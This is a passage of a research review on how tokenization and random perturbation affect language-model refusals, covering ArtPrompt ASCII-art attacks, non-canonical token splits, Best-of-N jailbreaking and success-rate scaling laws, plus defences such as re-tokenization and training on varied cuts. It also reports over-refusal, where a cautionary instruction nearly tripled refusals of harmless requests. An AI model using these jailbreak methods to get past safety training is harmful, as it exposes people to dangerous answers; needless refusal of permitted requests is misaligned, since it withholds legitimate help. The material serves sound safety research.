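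| Model | Ordinary text | One token per character | Invisible characters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 10.0% |

Splitting the text into single characters lowered these models' scores by 3 to 5 points, while the inserted characters lowered them by 51 and 84. Splitting alone lowered small models' scores more, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 82.8% to 69.6% and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9% to 24.0%.

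The tokenizer substantially reduced accuracy in one variation. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a single letter A each time instead of invisible characters, Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. They found that the tokenizer often joined the extra As to their neighbours. The anomaly disappeared once they forced it to keep every character separate. Wrong merges, like the "neg" in "youneg", can apparently confuse a model more than fragments do.

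Qwen3-30B often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. It produced whole words rather than deleting the noise one character at a time, which suggests it had already worked out the meaning. Telling it to remove the noise first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons inside the network that repair typos. They asked the model to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They used clean definitions, definitions with typos, and correctly spelt definitions split into as many tokens as the ones with typos. They then selected the neurons that were more active on the definitions with typos than on either of the other two kinds, so that extra tokens alone could not explain the activity.

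When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the top 0.5% of these neurons in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, accuracy on definitions with one typo fell from 86% to 73%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Accuracy on clean text fell from 100% to 84%, so the same neurons also help process ordinary text. They think the early and late layers repair a word from the pieces around it, while the middle layers use the wider context. *Word Form Matters* (2025) likewise found that models attend to the pieces of a scrambled word from the first layer.

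Zhuo and colleagues and Tsuji and colleagues both inserted characters and left the original letters in place, whereas leetspeak replaces letters. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested replacement in *SubTokenTest* by having models restore text with look-alike substitutions. GPT-5 restored 91% of the texts exactly and GPT-4 79%, but Qwen-2.5-7B restored none. Exact restoration is a strict standard, since OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, met it only 20% of the time even though its versions were on average 94% similar to the originals. The task can also take many tokens. GPT-5 used an average of 7,694 per text, while GPT-4 used 328.

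The tokenizer can explain part of why small models struggle to read leetspeak. But models mostly still refused leetspeak requests in the 2023 tests, so there are few refusal failures for it to explain. Even without a tokenizer, a byte-level model would still have to work out that the zero in "l0west" stands for an o.

### ArtPrompt

ASCII art hides a word more thoroughly than leetspeak does. It draws the word with ordinary characters, such as asterisks and slashes, so the word exists only in their arrangement. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models read such drawings and then used the drawings in an attack.

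Jiang and colleagues' recognition benchmark has 8,424 drawings of single letters and digits, in 234 fonts, and 8,000 drawings of strings of two to four characters. Their attack replaces a sensitive word in a harmful request with a drawing of the word, leaves the rest in English, and adds instructions for reading the drawing. They tried it with 50 requests on five models. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success.

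| Model | Single characters recognised | Strings recognised | Success, plain request | Success, one font | Success, several fonts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.50% | 0.10% | 0% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 25.19% | 3.26% | 0% | 16% | 32% |
| Claude 2 | 11.16% | 0.25% | 0% | 20% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.00% | 0.31% | 6% | 60% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.01% | 0.44% | 0% | 14% | 20% |

ASCII-art prompts had an average success rate of 52% with several fonts and 36% with one, compared with 1% for plain requests. But GPT-4, which recognised ASCII art best, identified only a quarter of the single characters and almost none of the strings. This fits badly with mismatched generalization, which requires a model to keep its abilities in the new form. If a model can't read the word drawn in ASCII art, it is unclear how it answers the request.

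Jiang and colleagues think the model guesses the drawn word from the rest of the sentence, while the drawing keeps that word from triggering a refusal. For example, if asked how long to bake a [drawing] made with flour, sugar and eggs, a model could give a useful answer about cake without reading the drawing. If so, the attack depends on how well the model can follow a whole sentence with one word drawn. A model could do this well even if it recognizes letters poorly, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure this ability.

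The benchmark probably also understates how well the models read the drawings in the attack. Its single-character scores average over all 234 fonts, while the attack mostly used fonts that the models read relatively well. Models can also read part of a word. GPT-3.5 got almost no strings completely right, but on average it matched about half of their characters.

Some of the variations suggest that reading the drawings did matter. Average success fell from 52% to 38% with fonts that the models read badly, and to 31% with the letters stacked vertically. These changes should have helped the attack if the drawings worked by being unreadable. Hiding two words instead of one, which leaves less context to guess from, lowered success on three models but raised it on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so guessing from context is unlikely to fully explain the attack's success, at least on those two.

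GPT-4's replies are hard to interpret for another reason. With several fonts, it refused only 2% of the requests, but only 32% of its replies got the top harm score. It may have misread the word in some of the other replies and answered a different question. Jiang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so they may also have missed refusals that GPT-4 worded differently.

The 52% measures the whole prompt, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the instructions around the drawing. They give the model a decoding exercise and then lead straight into the request, which could favour an answer in the way that competing objectives do. Zhang and colleagues found that instructions alone can produce much of the effect. Testing the same instructions with the plain word, and again with a blank, in place of the drawing would help isolate the drawing's effect, but none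 of the reported variations does either.

Jiang and colleagues also roughly tested the tokenizer's role by applying the re-tokenization defence. The attack's average success rate stayed at 52%. It fell from 78% to 54% on GPT-3.5 and from 52% to 30% on Claude 2, but rose on the other three models, including from 32% to 56% on GPT-4. If the attack depended on how the tokenizer normally splits the text, one would expect success to fall more consistently. However, the defence also put spaces into the drawings, which Jiang and colleagues suspect created a new font, so the test changed the text as well as the tokens.

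### Rows and columns

The tokenizer has a stronger claim to explain why models read the drawings so badly. Here is the letter F, four characters wide, with dots for the empty places:

```
####
#...
###.
#...
```

A model receives this as one long sequence. Each row takes up *W* characters plus a line break, so if rows and columns are numbered from zero, the character in row *r* and column *c* is at position *r*(*W* + 1) + *c*. In a byte sequence, marks directly above one another are therefore always *W* + 1 places apart. With *W* = 4, the four marks in the upright stroke are at positions 0, 5, 10 and 15.

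Now suppose a tokenizer joins each run of identical symbols into one token and keeps line breaks separate. The tokens containing the upright stroke are then at positions 0, 2, 5 and 8, so they are no longer evenly spaced. The second mark in the top row no longer has its own position because it is inside the token "####". Hou and colleagues describe the same problem in text maps and tables, where tokenizers merge symbols with neighbouring spaces, which hides the rows and columns.

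Bytes restore the spacing, but they don't give the model a two-dimensional view. The model still has to infer the drawing's width, *W*, which varies between drawings, and link positions that are *W* + 1 apart. Many drawings also omit trailing spaces. Without its dots, the F's upright stroke falls at byte positions 0, 5, 7 and 11, which is no more regular than the tokens were.

Tokenization doesn't completely destroy the layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line by adding up the lengths of the tokens. They could read this count from the model's internal activity with a typical error of about five characters, on lines of up to 150 characters. That is accurate enough for deciding when to start a new line of prose, the task they studied, but it may be too imprecise for making out a letter four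 characters wide.

Models can also recognise some drawings as wholes. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) reports preliminary work on Claude models that found an internal signal that responds both to the eyes in an ASCII face and to written descriptions of eyes. An @ sign activates the signal only after earlier lines have established the drawing, and the number of characters in each line affects the response. Moving the eyes above the rest of the face eliminated the response, presumably because the model reads from top to bottom and had not yet reached the rest of the face. A byte-level model that reads in the same order would have the same limitation.

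Models have become better at recognizing ASCII art since *ArtPrompt*, but in 2025 they still performed far worse than people. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark since updated with newer models, contains 3,526 drawings by human artists, with four possible answers for each. People scored about 98%, while guessing would give 25%. GPT-5 scored highest among models given the drawings as text, but the fifth-place model scored only 35.66%. Given the same drawings as images, GPT-5 scored 87.81%.

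When drawings were given as text, models did better on small ones, where a few neighbouring characters can reveal the subject, than on large ones. Jia and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer causes the difficulty, since it cuts one small drawing of a dog into 13 pieces without regard to its vertical layout. They did not test this by changing the tokenizer, and they also suggest that models may have seen too little ASCII art in training. *ASCIIBench* (2025) notes that pretraining data does contain ASCII art, but there may still be too little. The performance gap between text and images doesn't show which explanation is right, because an image gives the model the drawing's two-dimensional layout, which byte-level text input would not.

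Jiang and colleagues came close to testing whether models would refuse if a better form of input made the drawings easy to read. They trained GPT-3.5 on part of their benchmark, which raised its recognition of single characters from about 10% to 72% with no change of tokenizer. The share of its replies with the top harm score fell only from 72% to 64%, a difference of four requests out of 50, which could be chance. Further training can itself weaken a model's refusals, so it may have hidden some of the benefit of better reading. Even so, poor reading can't have been the main reason that GPT-3.5 answered, since it still answered most of the requests after it learned to read the letters far better. A tokenizer that scrambles rows and columns may still explain why a model misreads a drawn word.

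## The same text cut into different tokens

Leetspeak and ASCII art change both the text and the tokens, so results from them can't show which change mattered. A cleaner experiment keeps the text the same and changes only where it is split into tokens. The Llama 3 tokenizer always splits "penguin" into [p, enguin], but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which together spell the same word. Anyone who runs an open model can bypass the tokenizer and feed in [peng, uin] instead. The model has nothing to decode and the prompt needs no extra instructions, so any consistent change in the replies comes from the new split.

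Giving a model the same text cut into different tokens is the most direct test of the tokenizer explanation's prediction about cuts. Two groups ran such experiments in 2025, one mainly on ability and the other mainly on refusal.

### Reading an unfamiliar cut

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on questions from 20 benchmarks, covering topics such as school science, arithmetic and common sense. They split each prompt either randomly into smaller tokens than usual or into single characters. The table shows how much of its ordinary score each model kept.

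| Model | Random cuts | Single characters | Random cuts, multiple choice only | Random cuts, short answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 75.4% |

Results varied widely around the averages. On a set of school mathematics problems, random cuts lowered Qwen's score only from 87.3 to 81.2, while OLMo's score on an easy science test dropped from 85.4 to 48.4. Models that did better on ordinary text kept more of their score, and finer cuts generally lowered scores more than coarse ones.

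All three models kept more of their performance on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones. They write their replies in ordinary tokens even when the prompt is split unusually, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that having some of this normal text to build on helps a model do better.

A model can evidently make good use of token splits that were not used in its training, and sometimes they even improve its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as commas do, instead of from the left. Splitting program code into single characters raised the model's accuracy at describing the code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

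English results may overstate how robust the models are, though. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages. Random cuts lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by an average of 23.8%, Qwen3-8B's by 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B's by 9.9%, and English was among the more stable languages.

Unusual cuts usually make a prompt longer, and the added length alone might explain the loss of accuracy. In the earlier findings about ciphers, attacks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more. To control for length, Ghosh and Jyothi used only cuts with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the boundaries matters independently of length.

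### Refusing an unfamiliar cut

Geh and colleagues tested refusal on three small open models, using harmful requests from three published datasets. For each request, they used a search to choose a tokenization that made a compliant answer more likely, and compared it with the same request in its canonical tokenization. They collected 32 replies to each version.

They graded the replies with StrongREJECT, a method from Souly and colleagues that scores each reply from 0 to 1. Refusals score low, as do willing replies that are useless or off topic. A high score means the reply gives a relevant answer to the request. The table gives the mean score before and after the change in tokenization.

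| Model | AdvBench (520 requests) | Malicious (100 requests) | Masterkey (45 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | .023 → .275 | .176 → .517 | .272 → .451 |
| Gemma 2 2B | .020 → .150 | .042 → .104 | .219 → .290 |
| OLMo 2 7B | .015 → .214 | .036 → .238 | .231 → .370 |

The score rose in all nine comparisons. The proportional rise was largest on AdvBench, where the models had complied with almost nothing under the canonical tokenization. On Masterkey, the canonical versions already scored above .2, so there was less refusal left to remove.

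A mean of .275 could come from a few full answers or from many half-useful ones. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies, which helps distinguish these cases. It gave its highest harm grade to 1.06% of Llama 3's replies on AdvBench with canonical tokenizations and to 23.65% with the chosen ones. The share rose from 0.55% to 6.14% for Gemma 2 and from 0.29% to 10.79% for OLMo 2. Most replies still didn't receive the highest harm grade, even with tokenizations selected to produce it. Some of those were presumably refusals and others muddled answers, but the scores don't separate the two.

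Randomly drawn cuts also weakened refusal, although there is less evidence for this. Geh and colleagues drew 16 random cuts of a single harmful request at each distance from the canonical cut. Distance is the number of new tokens a cut introduces, so [peng, uin] is two away from [p, enguin]. The canonical cut tended to score lowest. OLMo 2's scores kept rising with distance, while Llama 3's rose and then fell.

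Splitting the harmful-answer rate into *q* × *s*, as we did earlier for ROT13, explains Llama 3's curve. As the tokenization moves further from the canonical one, the model refuses fewer of the requests it understands (*s* rises), but eventually it understands too little to give a useful answer (*q* falls). Geh and colleagues saw accuracy on 15 harmless quiz questions decline smoothly over the same range.

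An earlier sign of the effect appeared in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which tested breaking tokens at random as a defence and also measured how this affected plain harmful requests. The share that got harmful answers rose from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco, but fell from 78% to 73% on Falcon. Together with the single request above, this suggests that random cuts do modest damage and that the large numbers in the table depend heavily on selection.

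### Harmless requests as a control

This study didn't test its chat models on matched harmless requests, so their harm gap can't be calculated. The gap very probably shrank, because the models answered more harmful requests and presumably refused few harmless ones to begin with.

Geh and colleagues did include harmless questions when they tested Llama Guard, the safety classifier. With canonical cuts, it assigned harmful questions an average 0.91 probability of being unsafe and harmless ones 0.02. With the chosen cuts, the figures were 0.84 and 0.03. The difference, which works like a harm gap, fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

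This is an easy test for the classifier, because the search selected the cuts to work against a chat model instead. The harmless questions also came from a general question set, so they differed from the harmful ones in topic. The direction of the error is still informative, because three attacks that alter the text had the opposite effect on harmless questions, raising Llama Guard's average probability that they were unsafe to between 0.38 and 0.95. The classifier seems to have learned to associate the look of those attacks with unsafe content, perhaps because its training included them. Changing the cuts left the text looking normal and did not trigger this response.

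The same pattern appeared in Llama 3, where combining the chosen cuts with a text-based attack scored lower than using the cuts alone. On AdvBench, the best combination scored .113, compared with .275 for the cuts alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training had covered known text attacks, on purpose or by accident. If so, the model's refusals depended heavily on which forms its safety data included, as mismatched generalization would predict.

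### Why answering carries over better than refusing

Geh and colleagues attribute their result to a gap in safety training's coverage of tokenizations rather than writing styles. They argue that pretraining uses so much text that the model learns to understand sentences even when they are split into tokens in ways it never saw. Safety training uses much less text and only canonical tokenizations, so its effect may not generalize as far. They conclude that a full repair might require building safety into pretraining.

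Zheng and colleagues' finding about the source of fluency does not fit this account well. Models with only pretraining could not properly answer prompts split into single-character tokens. They produced strings like "I aam glade tio hear", and at best about 32% of their words appeared on a list of common English words. The models became fluent during post-training, mostly in its first stage, where they imitate example answers.

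To confirm this, they took a pretrained Llama model with about a billion parameters and tuned it on one dataset of instructions and answers. The tuned model replied to prompts split into single characters in fairly normal English, with about 79% of its words on the list. The effect of post-training on canonically tokenized text had carried over to tokenizations absent from the training data. If refusal doesn't spread only because post-training is small in scale, fluency shouldn't have spread either.

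When Zheng and colleagues trained the model without the markers that separate the instruction from the answer, the share of common words fell to 7%. When they kept the markers but put half of a continuous passage in each turn, the share was 18%. A plain question-and-answer layout worked well. The training apparently helped by teaching the model that a reply is a separate turn and needn't continue in the style of the prompt.

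Llama-3.1-8B learned to understand oddly cut words during pretraining. Asked to repeat one, it succeeded 90.8% of the time before post-training and 92.0% after. Neither version could reliably tell a correctly spelt word in an odd cut from a real misspelling (48.2% before and 55.8% after, where guessing gives 50%). Both seem to process the prompt as if it were badly misspelt, but the pretrained model imitates the apparent mistakes while the post-trained one answers in clean English.

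This suggests a reason for the asymmetry. The model can follow its habit of writing clean replies whatever the request says, but refusing depends on the request's content. After instruction tuning, the model answers by default, and something in the prompt has to trigger a refusal. If an unusual tokenization weakens that trigger, the model falls back to answering. Neither study tested this directly, but it explains both results without assuming that post-training never generalizes.

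The trigger is less certain, but it may be particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how models learn to refuse too much, trained models on harmful requests and added a refusal statement only to the responses for requests containing one chosen keyword, such as "kill" or "steal". It reports that each model then became less willing to answer harmless requests with the same keyword, while its treatment of other requests hardly changed. A refusal tied to the usual token for "kill" might not occur when the word is split into several tokens, but the study didn't test this. A harmless test would be to ask such a model how to kill a frozen computer program and see whether it is more willing to answer when "kill" is split.

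### Some cuts lose the word

A second possible explanation is that some cuts destroy a word's meaning inside the model but leave the rest of the sentence clear. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that models rebuild whole words from their pieces, mainly in the early and middle layers. But the researchers could not recover 23% of multi-token words from the model's internal state at the word's last piece.

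Busigin and Pinter (2026) examined when the rebuilding works in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They split words that normally form one token into two and compared the model's late internal state with its state for the intact word. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two states point in the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split as [po, or], but only 0.48 for "error" split as [err, or].

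Where a word is split can determine what the model predicts next. Splitting "Advanced" into [ad, vanced] led to much the same next-word predictions as the whole token. Splitting it into [advance, d] led the model to predict endings such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word like "draft" or "diet". Across all the words tested, the fifth that the model rebuilt best gave the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth it rebuilt worst.

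In one of the first layers, attention carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last piece, and the next component combines that signal with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found this two-step process in twelve models, where it finishes within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

A long request can be cut into tokens in so many ways that some cuts will make the sensitive word hard for the model to recognize while leaving the other words readable. The model could then infer the request from context without recognizing the word that would have prompted a refusal, as may also happen with the drawn word in *ArtPrompt*. The measurements above cover only single harmless words, so this explanation of missed refusals is still a guess.

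GPT-4 and Claude mostly refused requests in leetspeak, which is full of actual misspellings. This is some evidence against the simpler idea that unusual token splits succeed because the model processes them as misspellings. It doesn't rule the idea out, because those models were much stronger than the ones in the refusal study.

### Chosen cuts also damage ability

Part of the contrast between ability and refusal comes from how the researchers chose the cuts. Zheng and colleagues measured ability with random cuts, while Geh and colleagues used selected cuts for their main results on refusal. A search for the most damaging cut will find one that does more damage than the average cut, whether the target is ability or refusal.

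*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that difference can be on harmless questions. They trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using only canonical cuts, to answer questions about the letters in words. It got 94.0% right with canonical cuts and about 64% with random cuts. When they selected cuts to make it fail, accuracy dropped to 6.1%.

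Questions about letters are probably more sensitive to segmentation than most, so the fall would likely be smaller on other tasks. Still, the result shows that ability can also collapse when someone chooses the segmentation to make the model fail. Refusal may therefore be less unusual in its sensitivity to segmentation than a quick comparison of the two 2025 studies suggests. A fair comparison would measure ability and refusal on the same segmentations, using harmless and harmful requests on similar topics.

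One reason to think some asymmetry would survive is that a high StrongREJECT score requires a relevant answer, so the model must have understood the request in the high-scoring replies. Those tokenizations stopped the model from refusing but left it capable enough to answer, which is the combination that mismatched generalization describes.

### Training on many cuts

If the failure occurs because safety data contain only one tokenization of each request, adding other tokenizations should fix it. Jain and colleagues speculated in 2023 that fine-tuning on randomly split tokens could teach a model to refuse harmful requests however they are tokenized. *StochasTok* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to produce such splits by repeatedly picking a token and splitting it into two smaller ones from the same vocabulary, so that the model is trained on the same word in many forms.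 The method works with any ordinary tokenizer and can be applied after pretraining.

Steger and colleagues built on that method. When they trained their Llama model on letter questions in many random cuts, it lost no accuracy on random cuts. Its accuracy under the selected cuts was 69.6% instead of 6.1%. The trained model did no worse on ordinary prompts and takes no more compute to run.

They also trained a much smaller model on the random cuts at different stages. Using the cuts only in pretraining made the model slightly more robust, and adding them in fine-tuning helped much more. This is some evidence that safety can extend to unusual cuts without being built into pretraining. If refusal responds to this training as letter questions do, varying the cuts in later training might be enough.

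Ghosh and Jyothi had less success with a similar method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, showing it each question up to 30 times, split into tokens in various ways.

| Training | Canonical cuts | Random cuts | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies of each question | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies in systematically varied cuts | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

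Accuracy rose by three points on random cuts and by slightly more on canonical cuts, so the relative loss stayed the same. Repeating the questions with canonical cuts also produced most of the gain on random cuts. Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation, which seems generous given these figures, although it did avoid the extra brittleness that canonical repetition caused.

Two differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Steger and colleagues used about 10,000 training examples, each cut into tokens in ten ways, while the other study used 1,116. Their model also started out far more fragile on the task. More data and a weaker starting point both allow larger gains.

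All three of these training experiments measured correct answers, not refusal. The missing experiment would add harmful and harmless requests, tokenized in many different ways, to the safety training without changing the tokenizer. It would then measure the harm gap on tokenizations chosen to get past the trained model's refusals. Testing only on random tokenizations would be too easy, since models already refuse most harmful requests tokenized that way.

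### Re-tokenizing the input

A much easier fix is for developers to turn incoming tokens back into text and run the tokenizer again, so that the model always receives the canonical tokenization. This eliminates the failure without any new safety training. A byte-level model doesn't need this step.

This is nearly the reverse of the re-tokenization defence that researchers tried against ciphers and ASCII art, which moves the prompt away from the canonical cut. Jain and colleagues report that, on Vicuna, that defence lowered the success rate of an attack based on an added string of odd tokens from 79% to 52%. However, it also increased harmful answers to plain requests. Breaking up tokens to disrupt one attack may therefore slightly weaken refusal for all users.

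Geh and colleagues warn that restoring the canonical cut is a perfect solution only if no two tokens decode to the same string. They counted 8,381 pairs of tokens that do so in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Converting to text and back can therefore lose track of which token the user sent. That could inconvenience someone who needs a particular token, but it is hard to see how it would help an attacker, because retokenizing the text still produces the tokenizer's own cut.

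Services that accept only text split it into its canonical tokens, so their users can't submit [peng, uin]. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks, adds that some token sequences are unreachable because a tokenizer can merge the end of a user's text with the start of the surrounding template, which earlier tools had missed.

The practical danger is therefore mostly limited to open models, where a user controls the input and can skip the re-tokenizing step. Such a user could also retrain the model to stop refusing, so odd cuts add little to what they can already do. Geh and colleagues tested no chat model larger than 7 billion parameters, and it isn't known whether refusal in the largest models is equally sensitive. Larger models do lose less of their ability when text is cut in unusual ways. In the tests by Ghosh and Jyothi, the relative loss on a reading task was 14.6% for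 a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion. If refusals don't improve at the same pace, a larger model given an unusual cut would retain more ability that a user could misuse.

Someone who can submit only text has to change its characters to make the tokenizer split it in an unusual way, for example by capitalizing the "E" in "lowEst".

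## Best-of-N perturbation in text, images and audio

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as the capital letter in "lowEst", and new ones for each attempt. The paper tested the attack on text, images and speech. The altered request stays readable, so the model doesn't have to decode it, and the attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

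The attack counts as successful on a request if any attempt gets a harmful answer. Its success rates therefore can't be compared directly with most of those for Base64 and ciphers, which came from a single attempt per request.

### The original experiment

Hughes and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. In text, they scrambled letters inside words, changed capitals and replaced a few characters. For images, they put the request into a picture and varied the lettering and the background. For audio, they took recordings of people reading the requests aloud and varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sound. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request in text and 7,200 in images and audio.

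GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked every answer it flagged. An answer counted if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. The table shows the share of requests that eventually got such an answer.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

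When Hughes and colleagues asked each question once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests (one of 159) and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. Best-of-N text attacks succeeded on at least about 50% of the requests for all eight systems they tested, including a Llama 3 model with an added defence called circuit breaking (52%). On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successful attacks took no more than 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

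### Newer models

All of these models are now out of date. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the text attack with 1,000 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on 88.6% or 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and on 88.0% or 97.6% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, depending on which of two automatic judges graded the answers. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes did worse than a specially trained attack, but they had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order.

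For speech, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of ordinary recordings. With 20 attempts, changes to the sound signal, such as tempo and noise, raised this to 22.3%. Changes to the speaker's voice, accent, emotion or language raised it to 45.8%. Some of each increase comes from having 20 attempts instead of one, and changing the language alters more than the sound.

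A cautionary instruction reduced the two rates to 2.2% and 9.8%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. The models were therefore safer partly because they refused more requests of all kinds.

These replications used open or smaller models. Tests of some leading 2026 models with other attacks allow a rough comparison. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest attack, which adapted its prompt as it went along, got harmful answers in 8.52% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.02% on Fable 5 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1. These rates are per attempt, so they aren't directly comparable with the much higher Best-of-N figures, which count a request as successful if any of its attempts succeeds. A small chance per attempt can still produce a high success rate after many attempts.

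### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt at a request has the same probability *p* of getting a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent. All *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000, even though the model is no more likely to fail on the last attempt than on the first. Real requests differ in difficulty. The table compares a set in which every request has *p* = 0.001 with a set in which half have *p* = 0.01 and half *p* = 0.0001.

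| Attempts | Every request at 0.001 | Half at 0.01, half at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 82% |

The mixed set starts with a higher attack success rate because its easier half takes few attempts to jailbreak, but it later falls behind because the harder half takes many more. At 10,000 attempts, nearly all the attacks that still fail are in the harder half.

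The same formula applies to grading mistakes. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts each, 63% of requests will have at least one false success, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. It therefore matters that Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers by hand.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open model, 100 times each without changing them. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, while one that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing did so for half of them. With a single attempt per request, both judges counted none. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so even this simple experiment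 doesn't give one clear success rate.

Its safety lesson is still fairly clear. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try, with no disguise involved.

### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of attempts in a regular way, which they fitted with the formula

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, log is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately to each model and medium. Every tenfold increase in *N* divides −log(ASR) by 10^*b*.

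On text, for example, the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 to 0.25. If −log(ASR) shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts, that factor is about 1.9 and *b* is about 0.28. The formula then gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts.

Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across models and media. They tended to underestimate the rates for the models that ended highest.

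The formula for a single request contains no power law, which appears only in the average over requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this on the data from the original study in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that, for each request taken alone, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially, as the formula predicts.

The power law comes from the spread in difficulty across requests. After *N* attempts, a request with *p* well above 1/*N* has almost certainly succeeded, and one with *p* well below 1/*N* almost certainly hasn't. The share of requests that haven't succeeded is therefore roughly the share with *p* below 1/*N*. If that share shrinks by the same factor each time 1/*N* drops tenfold, the average follows a power law. When ASR is high, −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR, the share that hasn't succeeded, which explains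 the form of the fitted formula.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a precise version of this. The average follows a power law with exponent *b* if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1). This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, with success rising faster than any power law. Every request to it succeeded within the allowed attempts, and there was no tail of very hard ones.

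Feng and colleagues assumed that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and derived almost the same law from it. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts gave an average error of 12.04 points. That method sets *p* to zero for any request where all 100 attempts failed, when its true *p* may just be small.

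There is now some dispute about whether the law is a power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that it depends on the hardest requests. The share of requests not yet jailbroken falls as a power of *N* if some requests have a *p* arbitrarily close to zero, but the decline eventually becomes exponential if even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success. The mixed set in the table has a minimum *p* of 0.0001, so its decline becomes exponential at around 10,000 attempts.

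Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, goes further and argues that there is no fixed exponent. In tests with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli thinks the curve ends exponentially because the test set is finite, so it has a hardest request, and that request alone determines the end of the curve. A fit of this kind to the first 100 attempts misjudged the share of requests that had still not succeeded later by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another.

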